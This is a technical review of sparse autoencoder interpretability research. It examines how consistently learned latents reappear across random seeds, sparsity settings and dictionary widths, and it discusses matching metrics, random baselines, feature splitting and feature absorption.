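
| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder matchings agree | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
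|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

At 5 million tokens, the average decoder cosine after matching was 0.454. By the threshold, the small SAE shared almost no features with the reference, although two separate matchings gave the same counterpart for two thirds of its latents. The threshold does not distinguish these partial matches from unrelated pairs. However, the first column may overstate the overlap. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 latents, this is very unlikely to be chance, so the runs probably started from the same weights. Latents that had moved little during training would then match simply because they started out the same.

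A cosine threshold of 0.7 is also less strict than it sounds. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and since 0.7² is 0.49, about half of one vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other. Matching at this threshold is not transitive. If latent X has a cosine of 0.7 with Y, and Y has a cosine of 0.7 with Z, then X and Z can be about 91 degrees apart. A catalogue that passed a label from one dictionary to the next could therefore attach it to an unrelated latent, even if every match met the threshold.

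Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE. Raising it always produced fewer stable latents and more unstable ones, but the types stayed in the same order. The choice of 0.7 is therefore unlikely to change how training methods rank. The percentage of latents that two dictionaries share, however, means little without the threshold used to calculate it.

### The score of two random dictionaries

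Even dictionaries of random vectors have a similarity above zero, because each latent has thousands of candidates for its closest partner. The cosine of two random vectors with $n$ entries averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The best of $M$ candidates is several standard deviations higher, somewhat below

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}.$$

For GPT-2 Small, with $n=768$ and 16,384 latents, the expected maximum cosine similarity by chance is about 0.14. This baseline rises slowly with the width of the dictionary and falls as the activation vectors gain dimensions. It is lower for one-to-one matching than for nearest-neighbour matching, since one-to-one matching cannot pair many latents with their nearest neighbours.

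A cosine of 0.7 would be more than 19 standard deviations from zero for random vectors in GPT-2 Small, so individual matches at that threshold are not due to chance. The random baseline matters for averages, especially in small models. Liu calculated this baseline in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* from the statistics of random unit vectors, and the predictions came within 0.03% of simulated baselines for vectors with 128 to 1,024 entries. For a small transformer with 128-entry vectors, trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the dictionaries' reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At that point the decoder vectors of different runs were no more alike than random ones, but they converged over more than a thousand epochs to a mean maximum cosine of 0.73.

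Liu reports this as 2.44 times the random level, which puts the baseline at about 0.30. Such ratios are hard to compare between models because the baseline limits how high they can go. With a baseline of 0.30, even identical dictionaries would reach only 3.3 times random, so the ratios of 4.3 to 4.7 for the larger Pythia-410M do not show that its dictionaries agree better. The similarity also depends on when it is measured. When Liu restarted latents that had stopped firing, it jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and later dropped below that of runs without restarts.

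*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that in SAEs trained with little computing power on a stored set of activations, reconstruction could look converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Stopping training when the loss levelled off would therefore produce a dictionary that reconstructs well but whose latents would not reappear in another run. Longer training brought the decoder vectors closer together, but agreement in when latents fire and what they do lagged behind. The paper recommends reporting several measures together, including reconstruction, decoder similarity relative to the baseline and agreement on new activations.

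Other common tests of SAEs can't replace the baseline, because *SAEBench* and similar suites score the usefulness of one dictionary at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that such scores can depend little on the learned directions. SAEs with directions or activation patterns fixed at random values did about as well as fully trained ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90), finding a given concept in a few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and editing the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). Two SAEs with different random directions could therefore do well on all three tests while their decoder similarity stayed at the baseline.

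Besides a random dictionary, another useful control is to train SAEs on a model whose own weights are random. Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, and the share of stable latents fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds. The agreement between SAEs for the real GPT-2 is therefore not merely a by-product of the training procedure. Labels were much less sensitive to whether GPT-2 had been trained, and some labels for the random model still got high detection scores.

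### Same direction, different behavior

Decoder similarity concerns only what a latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, set two other measures beside it. Activation similarity compares when two latents fire, and how strongly:

$$\rho(i,j)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

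Here $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the latents' values on the same token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens. The result is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their values are always proportional. Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when a researcher removes each latent's contribution separately.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even between SAEs with perfect reconstruction. If two latents have the same decoder vector but one fires only in program code and the other only in prose, their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. The reverse happens when a model always uses two perpendicular directions together and each latent represents one of them. If the rest of the model is linear, causal similarity equals activation similarity times the cosine of the two decoder vectors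 after the later layers have transformed them. Latents that never fire together therefore have a causal similarity of zero, however close their directions are. Latents with perpendicular decoder vectors can have identical effects if the later layers map both directions to the same output.

The paper proposes optimal transport, which divides each latent among several partners instead of making a yes-or-no match. A latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. The method distributes the weights of one dictionary over the latents of the other at the lowest total transport cost, which is higher between less similar latents. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two latents from different runs both fired most on "mom", "dad" and "my". A one-to-one rule would have paired them, but optimal transport showed that they matched unequally. On stories about families,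 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, where it made up only 55% of the second latent's weight.

The more detailed comparison requires more choices, including the test text and how to weight latents. On the same five SAEs, the average cost was 2.6% higher for stories about families than for stories about animals, so results can depend on the test text, though the difference was not reliable in larger models. Weighting by activation reduces the influence of rare latents, but they remain a large source of disagreement. In three larger models, the least active latents, which together had only 10% of total activation, accounted for 28–40% of the cost.

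To find out which matching method is best, researchers need a test that does not rely on the similarity measure. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares methods for matching latents between layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. It uses a language model to judge how similar the matched latents are, and replaces one latent with the other to see how well the original model still works. Gerasimov and colleagues mention an anonymous 2026 benchmark, *Benchmarking Cross-Seed Feature Correspondence in Sparse Autoencoders*, that applies removal and replacement tests to cosine and optimal-transport matching between seeds.

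The most detailed results come from image models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs in each of three settings on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li sampled 128 latents per SAE and matched them to latents in the other four by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. For each pair, Li subtracted the original latent's contribution from the activations, recorded the change in the network's output, and repeated this for its match. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the original latent's change.

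| Setting | Passed, of 2,560 pairs | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

No pair with a cosine of 0.7 or less passed in these settings, and no pair passed after Li shuffled the matches. So the usual threshold discarded only pairs that behaved differently, but it kept many such pairs. Li also copied each SAE and swapped the encoder vectors among the copy's latents, leaving the decoder vectors unchanged. None of the 640 pairs tested passed, although all had a decoder cosine of exactly 1.

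Running the rest of the network for every latent is slow, so Li also compared what the two latents add at the layer itself. The relative squared error is

$$1+r^2-2\,r\,c\,\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation similarity and $r$ the ratio of the two latents' overall strengths. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible value is $1-(c\rho)^2$. The limit in Li's test corresponds to an error of 0.25, so the product $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 cannot reach that even if both latents fire on exactly the same tokens with proportional strength.

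This comparison needs less compute than the full test and wrongly predicted its outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86, although Li had tuned its thresholds in advance, setting the decoder threshold at 0.96. Neither rule can completely replace the full test. One pair had an error of only 0.178 at the layer but 0.451 at the output, and it kept failing on new images. The formula applies to any SAE, but the proportions may differ for language models. A threshold of 0.7 is too low for researchers who want to replace one latent with another in an experiment.

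## What changes when only the random seed changes

To find out whether a feature belongs to the model or to one training run, researchers retrain an SAE from different random weights, keeping the model, layer, training text, width and sparsity the same. Paulo and Belrose also kept the training data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so that only the starting weights differed. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, but warn that a shared data order probably makes runs easier to match. Two teams training their own dictionaries will usually use different data orders, so their dictionaries will probably agree somewhat less than those in these experiments.

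### How much two runs have in common

The main figures come from three studies of TopK SAEs:

| Study | Source of activations | Width | Runs | Training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, sixth MLP block | 32,768 | 9 | 8 billion | 42% of features shared by two runs |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 | 3 | 500 million | PW-MCC of 0.82 |
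| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | 96 | 1 billion | mean reappearance rate of 0.75 |

The 42% figure uses Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which requires both the encoder and decoder vectors to match. When they compared all nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero, so more runs would probably not find a counterpart for every latent. Two runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP block of the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

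Such percentages can vary widely. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported 53% for the same Pythia setup and rule. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 reported that runs shared more than 90% of their latents.

Across Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 SAEs, many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in about half. Stable latents made up 52% of the dictionary and unstable ones 10%. A broader survey in the same paper lists 45% and 8% for the same model, layer and width, so the shares are uncertain by several points. The mean reappearance rate of 0.75 means that, on average, three quarters of the latents in one run have a match in another. That is far more than 42%, but the matching rule is looser because it ignores the encoder vectors, and the dictionary is half as wide.

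This agreement depends on what GPT-2 has learned, because the stable group collapsed in the control with a randomly initialized GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues call this a dead-salmon control, after a brain-imaging study that seemed to find activity in a dead salmon. The control does not establish whether GPT-2 itself uses the stable directions as separate units.

### Shared features and average similarity

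Song and colleagues found a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia 160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B, and concluded that consistency of about 0.80 is achievable. This result and the "30% shared" figure measure different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. The share is the fraction of latents whose partner passes a cosine threshold, while PW-MCC averages the cosines of all pairs, including those below the threshold. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69, the PW-MCC would be 0.69 and the share above 0.7 would be zero.

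*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports several measures for one set of SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. The average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbor in another run was 0.48, and 48% of latents had a neighbor with a cosine above 0.7. Only 1.7% met Paulo and Belrose's rule for a shared feature.

The choice of measure does not explain the whole difference, because Song and colleagues' dictionaries did agree more. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries, the average cosine was only 0.72 even for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed, so the average over all latents should be lower. Song and colleagues got 0.82 on the same model, and 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Their dictionaries were half as wide, came from the residual stream instead of an MLP block, and used the number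 of active latents that had given the highest agreement. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

### Which latents reappear

Rare latents change the most from run to run. Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs from two TopK dictionaries by how often they fire:

| Firings per million tokens | Pairs | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
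| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

One proposed explanation is that a dictionary has too few latents for all the features in the model, and common features get more than their share. An experiment tested this on artificial data with 800 true features in ten groups, some much more common than others, and a dictionary of only 80 latents. The number of latents for a group grew roughly with the group's frequency to the power of 1.34, so a group ten times as common got about 22 times as many. This left few latents for the rare groups, and which rare features get one can vary between runs. The experiment shows that this mechanism can work, but it is harder to establish whether it is the main cause in language models, because nobody has a list of their true features.

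How often an individual latent fires is still a poor predictor of whether it has a counterpart in another run. The large standard deviations in the table mean that many rare latents have a close counterpart. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fire most often tended to appear in all nine runs and the rarest in only one, but many latents without a counterpart fired more often than those found in all nine. In GPT-2, the average stable latent fired on 0.44% of tokens and the average unstable latent on 0.18%.

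Lim and colleagues tested how well measurements from a single run predict which latents are stable. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Firing frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia 70M and 0.49 on GPT-2. The best single predictor on Pythia 70M, at 0.82, was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Six measurements together scored 0.87.

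Latents in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would be forced to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. The matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and the next-closest latents did not. This is evidence against the possibility that latents in crowded regions passed the 0.7 threshold by matching the wrong neighbor. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run needs to represent, but they have not tested this.

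Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. In the labels that Gerasimov and colleagues print, unstable latents often respond to word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones respond to phrases, such as "no longer" and similar negations.

### Sparsity, training time and width

TopK SAEs trained with different seeds agree less as *k*, the number of latents they may use per token, increases. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia 160M, and Gerasimov and colleagues found it on GPT-2. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising *k* from 32 to 80 reduced the stable share from 62% to 50% and increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%, although explained variance improved from 0.86 to 0.90.

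The drop can be far steeper. Lim and colleagues did three training runs on Pythia 70M at each of three values of *k* and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at *k* = 64, 56% at 128 and only 3% at 256. Dead latents explain part of the drop, since 69% of latents never fired at *k* = 256, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. This model's activation vectors have 512 entries, so a description with 256 active latents is hardly sparse.

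Setting *k* too low can hurt feature recovery. On artificial data in which exactly eight features were active at a time, Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs recovered the true features best at *k* = 8. Recovery fell sharply below eight and more gradually above it. With too few active latents, an SAE has to merge features or leave some out.

Longer training brings runs closer together but does not remove all the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of latents fell early, to about 10% after one billion tokens, and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly. In Lim and colleagues' runs at *k* = 64, most of the gain came earlier. Of the latents that matched in both other runs or in neither, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Reconstruction needs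 far less data. SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 25 or 50 million tokens usually preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the 500-million-token reference.

The effect of width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents with a match in another run was 92% at a width of 512, 87% at 4,096 and 55% at 32,768, though the widest SAEs also had twice as many active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compared three widths in several models, and the unstable share moved in both directions:

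| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

A wider dictionary was more stable at layer 4 of both small models and less stable in the later layers. The jump in the unstable share to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia is so large that it may reflect a training problem at that width, but the paper does not investigate it. The unstable share also varied greatly by layer, falling from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10 in GPT-2 at a width of 16,384. Paulo and Belrose found a different pattern in Pythia, with similar overlap throughout the middle layers and less in the early layers and the last one.

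Other details of the training recipe may matter more than any of these settings. Jedryszek and Crook trained ordinary TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, as Lim and colleagues did. At every *k* from 40 to 320, fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, and fewer than 2% met the strict rule. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of their latents had a decoder match in both of two other runs at *k* = 64. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as wide, but doubling the width had a much smaller effect in most of the comparisons above. The cause of the difference is unknown. A figure for one set of SAEs is therefore a poor guide to another set, even for the same model and layer.

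### What happens when unstable latents are removed

A catalogue could drop unstable latents if they did nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues tested their importance by removing latents from the SAE's reconstruction and measuring the damage. Because unstable latents fire less often, they removed four unstable latents in one test for every stable latent they removed in another. This more than compensates for the difference, since stable latents fire only about 2.4 times as often. Removing the unstable latents changed explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable ones lowered it much more. The model's next-token predictions followed the same pattern when it ran on the reduced reconstructions.

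But Gerasimov and colleagues chose the latents at random, and an average over random latents can hide a few with very large effects. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removed latents one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. In seven of the ten models tested, the top 50 were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. In the two Gemma 2 models they were more reproducible, with 87% and 92% of the top 50 shared.

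Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. They make the activations in the middle layers of many models vary mostly along a single direction, which accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2.

An SAE can rebuild such a direction in more than one way. Suppose the direction is (1, 0). One latent with the decoder vector (1, 0) can rebuild it at a value of 1. Two latents with the vectors (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) can also rebuild it, each at a value of 1, because their second entries cancel. Training a TopK SAE doesn't favor the single latent as long as the SAE has active latents to spare. Infinitely many other combinations also work, and each run learns a different one.

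The latents in these combinations make up only about 1% of a dictionary, but removing one of them leaves the others' second entries uncancelled. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-ranked latent that lies outside the dominant direction, and this caused 88–100% of the damage. Many of the latents rank high because removing them breaks a cancellation, so their high rank is not evidence that they represent important concepts.

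The results of the two studies are therefore compatible. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation (0.11 to 0.19) between importance and reproducibility. The top-ranked latents are an exception, which still matters in practice because researchers often choose which latents to study by removing them and looking for the largest effect. In GPT-2, this method would mostly select latents that another run does not contain.

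### Why studies disagree about ReLU and TopK

Paulo and Belrose compared several types of SAE on GPT-2. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap between runs than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. So did Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU dictionaries the most stable, again on GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
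|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Song and colleagues found the reverse. On Pythia 160M, TopK had a PW-MCC of 0.82, Gated 0.74, JumpReLU 0.49 and ReLU 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK led again with 0.79, JumpReLU rose to 0.74, and ReLU came last with 0.57.

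The difference in metrics probably doesn't account for this, so the ReLU dictionaries in the two studies likely do differ in how well they agree between runs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' sparser ReLU dictionary, 81% of latents had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. Even if all the remaining cosines were zero, the average cosine with the nearest neighbor would be at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.54. One-to-one matching could lower this a little, but probably not to the 0.47 that Song and colleagues measured, since the two rules usually give nearly the same matches.

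Dead latents are a plausible reason for the gap. Song and colleagues report many of them in their ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries and few in their TopK and Gated ones. A latent that never fires is unlikely to converge to the same direction in every run, but PW-MCC still counts it. Computing PW-MCC on live latents alone would show how much of the gap dead latents explain.

Tuning may also have favored TopK. For each type, Song and colleagues picked the settings with the highest PW-MCC, without requiring equal sparsity. On Pythia, the best TopK setting was *k* = 20, well below the 64 in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment. A small *k* generally helps agreement. The best ReLU setting was the strongest penalty Song and colleagues tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. On Gemma, though, the best ReLU penalty was in the middle of the range, and ReLU still came last.

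Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for TopK, which they tested on artificial data with exactly three active features per example. The TopK dictionary's similarity to the true features was 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. This test favors TopK, because they set *k* to the correct number, and real activations have no fixed number of active features.

Poorer reconstruction is at most part of the reason ReLU dictionaries are more stable than TopK dictionaries. At about 60 active latents, ReLU explains 83% of the variance and TopK 89%, and an SAE that captures less may avoid the parts on which runs disagree. But when ReLU has the 91 active latents it needs to reconstruct almost as well as TopK does with 32, it still has the larger stable share, 76% against 62%. JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK when both explain 90.2% of the variance.

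Paulo and Belrose conjecture that features change with the seed because the SAE loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, and different starting weights can lead to different ones. TopK may make this worse because a tiny change in a score can switch a latent on or off. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that the fixed budget of active latents causes the instability, since TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally stable in their runs. Neither paper tests its explanation separately.

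Delisle and Tan tested one cause directly by adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and changing nothing else. The penalty favors the single latent in the example above, because it needs a total value of 1 and the pair needs 2. With five seeds at each penalty strength, the share of top-50 latents common to two runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the average number of active latents stayed near 64 and the reconstruction error hardly changed. The result fits a comparison across eight models, where runs shared 95–100% of the top 50 with ReLU and 5.5–90% with TopK.

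In a second test, they kept the ordinary TopK loss but started one latent along the dominant direction. The proportion of the top 50 latents shared between runs rose from 5.5% to 68%, though reconstruction was slightly worse. Both tests concern the latents with the largest effects, which are a small part of the dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the training data, the top 50 became far more reproducible, but runs still shared only 44–68% of their latents across the whole dictionary. Most of the disagreement between TopK runs must therefore have other causes.

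## What changes when the dictionary is larger

A wider dictionary has room for more features, but only some latents from a smaller dictionary carry over unchanged. Others split into more specific latents, and some seem to keep their meaning but stop firing on particular words. These changes add to the differences between seeds, which some studies found to be larger in wider dictionaries.

### Feature splitting

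In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues described it in 2023 in a one-layer model. One of their smaller dictionaries had a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents covered the same kind of text: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ASCII characters.

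Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) saw the same thing in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the model's middle layer. A smaller dictionary had a latent for San Francisco in general, while the largest had one for the Golden Gate Bridge and, close to it, latents for other places in the city, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio.

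Some new latents represent concepts that the smaller dictionary missed, rather than splits of its existing latents. For example, a larger Claude dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary generally has to be wider to have latents for rarer concepts, and they describe even their full set of latents as incomplete. In their largest dictionary, 65% of the 34 million latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. That left about 12 million working latents in the largest dictionary.

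Splitting by itself does little harm. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found a Gemma Scope dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". A researcher who finds both can still study all tokens that start with the letter, and the finer division is more useful for some purposes.

### Feature absorption

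Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent has taken over its role. The main example from Chanin and colleagues is latent 6510 in a 16K dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. It fires on most tokens that start with S, and anyone who read its top examples would label it "starts with S". But it does not fire on the token "short". Latent 1085 fires there instead, as it does on variants such as "SHORT".

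Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to find the direction for "starts with S" in the activations, so that they could see where the information about the first letter had gone. The decoder vector of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on its own tokens, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" latent weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than removing any other latent did. When they first removed the S direction from the latent's decoder vector, removing the rest of its contribution had no significant effect.

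When a feature splits cleanly, the narrower latents together cover the old feature. After absorption, the general latent remains and looks right, but it fails to activate on some inputs that fit its label. Nobody could guess these exceptions from the latent's top examples, so the label can be misleading.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the word "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. An ordinary S word has the activation $s$, and "short" has $s+t$. Suppose that 100 tokens include 20 ordinary S words and 5 occurrences of "short". Two dictionaries reconstruct all of them perfectly:

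| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors | $s$ and $t$ | $s$ and $s+t$ |
| Encoder vectors | $s$ and $t$ | $s-t$ and $t$ |
| Values on an ordinary S word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Values on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Sum of all values | 20 + 5 × 2 = 30 | 20 + 5 × 1 = 25 |

In the right-hand column, the first latent does not activate on "short" because $(s-t)\cdot(s+t)=1-1=0$. The L1 penalty in the last row is therefore lower with absorption. The decoder vector $s+t$ in this example has length greater than one. If its length is fixed at one, as is usual, the second latent has to activate at 1.41, and the sum is about 27, still below 30. A penalty on the number of active latents also favors absorption, since "short" needs one latent instead of two.

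Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the second latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the general direction. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, and the expected L1 penalty is

$$p_{\text{general only}} + (2-\delta)\,p_{\text{both}},$$

where the two $p$ terms are the probabilities that the general feature occurs alone and that both features occur. The penalty falls as $\delta$ rises, so training favors full absorption as long as the specific feature occurs at all.

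The argument depends on a hierarchy, in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one. In one experiment, an SAE recovered all four artificial features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another. A weaker form appeared even when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, with the general latent still firing when both features were present, but at a noticeably lower value.

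### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues used first letters to measure absorption because the correct answer is known for every token. They tested all the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with 16K or 65K latents, in four steps:

1. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the latent that best identifies the letter, or several latents if the feature had split.
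2. They collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were silent.
3. They estimated how much each active latent contributed to the model's choice of the correct letter. A token counted as a case of absorption if one latent contributed far more than any other and its decoder vector pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction.
4. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe got right.

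Every dictionary they tested showed absorption, including L1 and TopK dictionaries they trained for other small models. The rate was higher in wider and in sparser dictionaries, with no obvious pattern by layer. The paper shows the rates only in graphs, but *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of 0.49 on the same task for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active per token.

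This measure undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several latents share the general latent's role or where the general latent fires weakly. But absorption may also be unusually frequent for first letters, because many common words have their own latent, which could absorb the word's first letter. The rate of 0.49 for spelling is therefore not an estimate for features in general.

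Absorption also affects features that represent meaning. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of several widths on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the dictionary with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent.

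Changing the sparsity doesn't solve the problem. In the sparsest Gemma Scope dictionaries, the first-letter latents rarely fired on a wrong token but missed many right ones. In the least sparse dictionaries, they missed few right tokens but fired on many wrong ones. None did as well as the linear probe. *SynthSAEBench*, a test set of artificial data with known features, shows the same trade-off, so it is not specific to Gemma.

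### Looking for a canonical list

A dictionary of the right width might still contain the model's true features if splitting and absorption went away at that width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) set out three requirements for a list of such features. It must be unique, with no alternative versions; complete, with no features missing; and atomic, with no units that break down into simpler ones. The seed experiments already count against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues devised one test for completeness and another for atomicity.

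**Stitching** tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by inserting latents from a larger one. If an added latent lowers the reconstruction error, it contributes information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE adds it twice. Testing every combination is impossible, so the method sorts the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller one. Those below a threshold are "novel" latents, and the rest are "reconstruction" latents.

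The main experiments used eight ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier blog post on the same work, give the full results for the two smallest. They added each of the 1,536 latents of the larger one to the smaller one separately:

| Effect on the error | Novel (cosine up to 0.7) | Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) |
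|---|---|---|
| Falls | 628 | 281 |
| Rises | 29 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary at once reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to it and relates to words such as "suggest" and "note". When "make sure" appeared in the text, the smaller dictionary's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's.

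The sorting is imperfect, since almost a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width, 94% of the latents had a counterpart above 0.7, while Bussmann and Leask put the share at about 65% across different widths. Most of the novelty therefore comes from the added width rather than from retraining. TopK dictionaries would need the same-width comparison too, because far more of their latents change with the seed.

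Stitching shows that each smaller dictionary is incomplete compared with a larger one, but it cannot show that every dictionary would be incomplete, however large. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the researchers also had to lower the threshold to 0.4 to separate latents that helped from latents that hurt.

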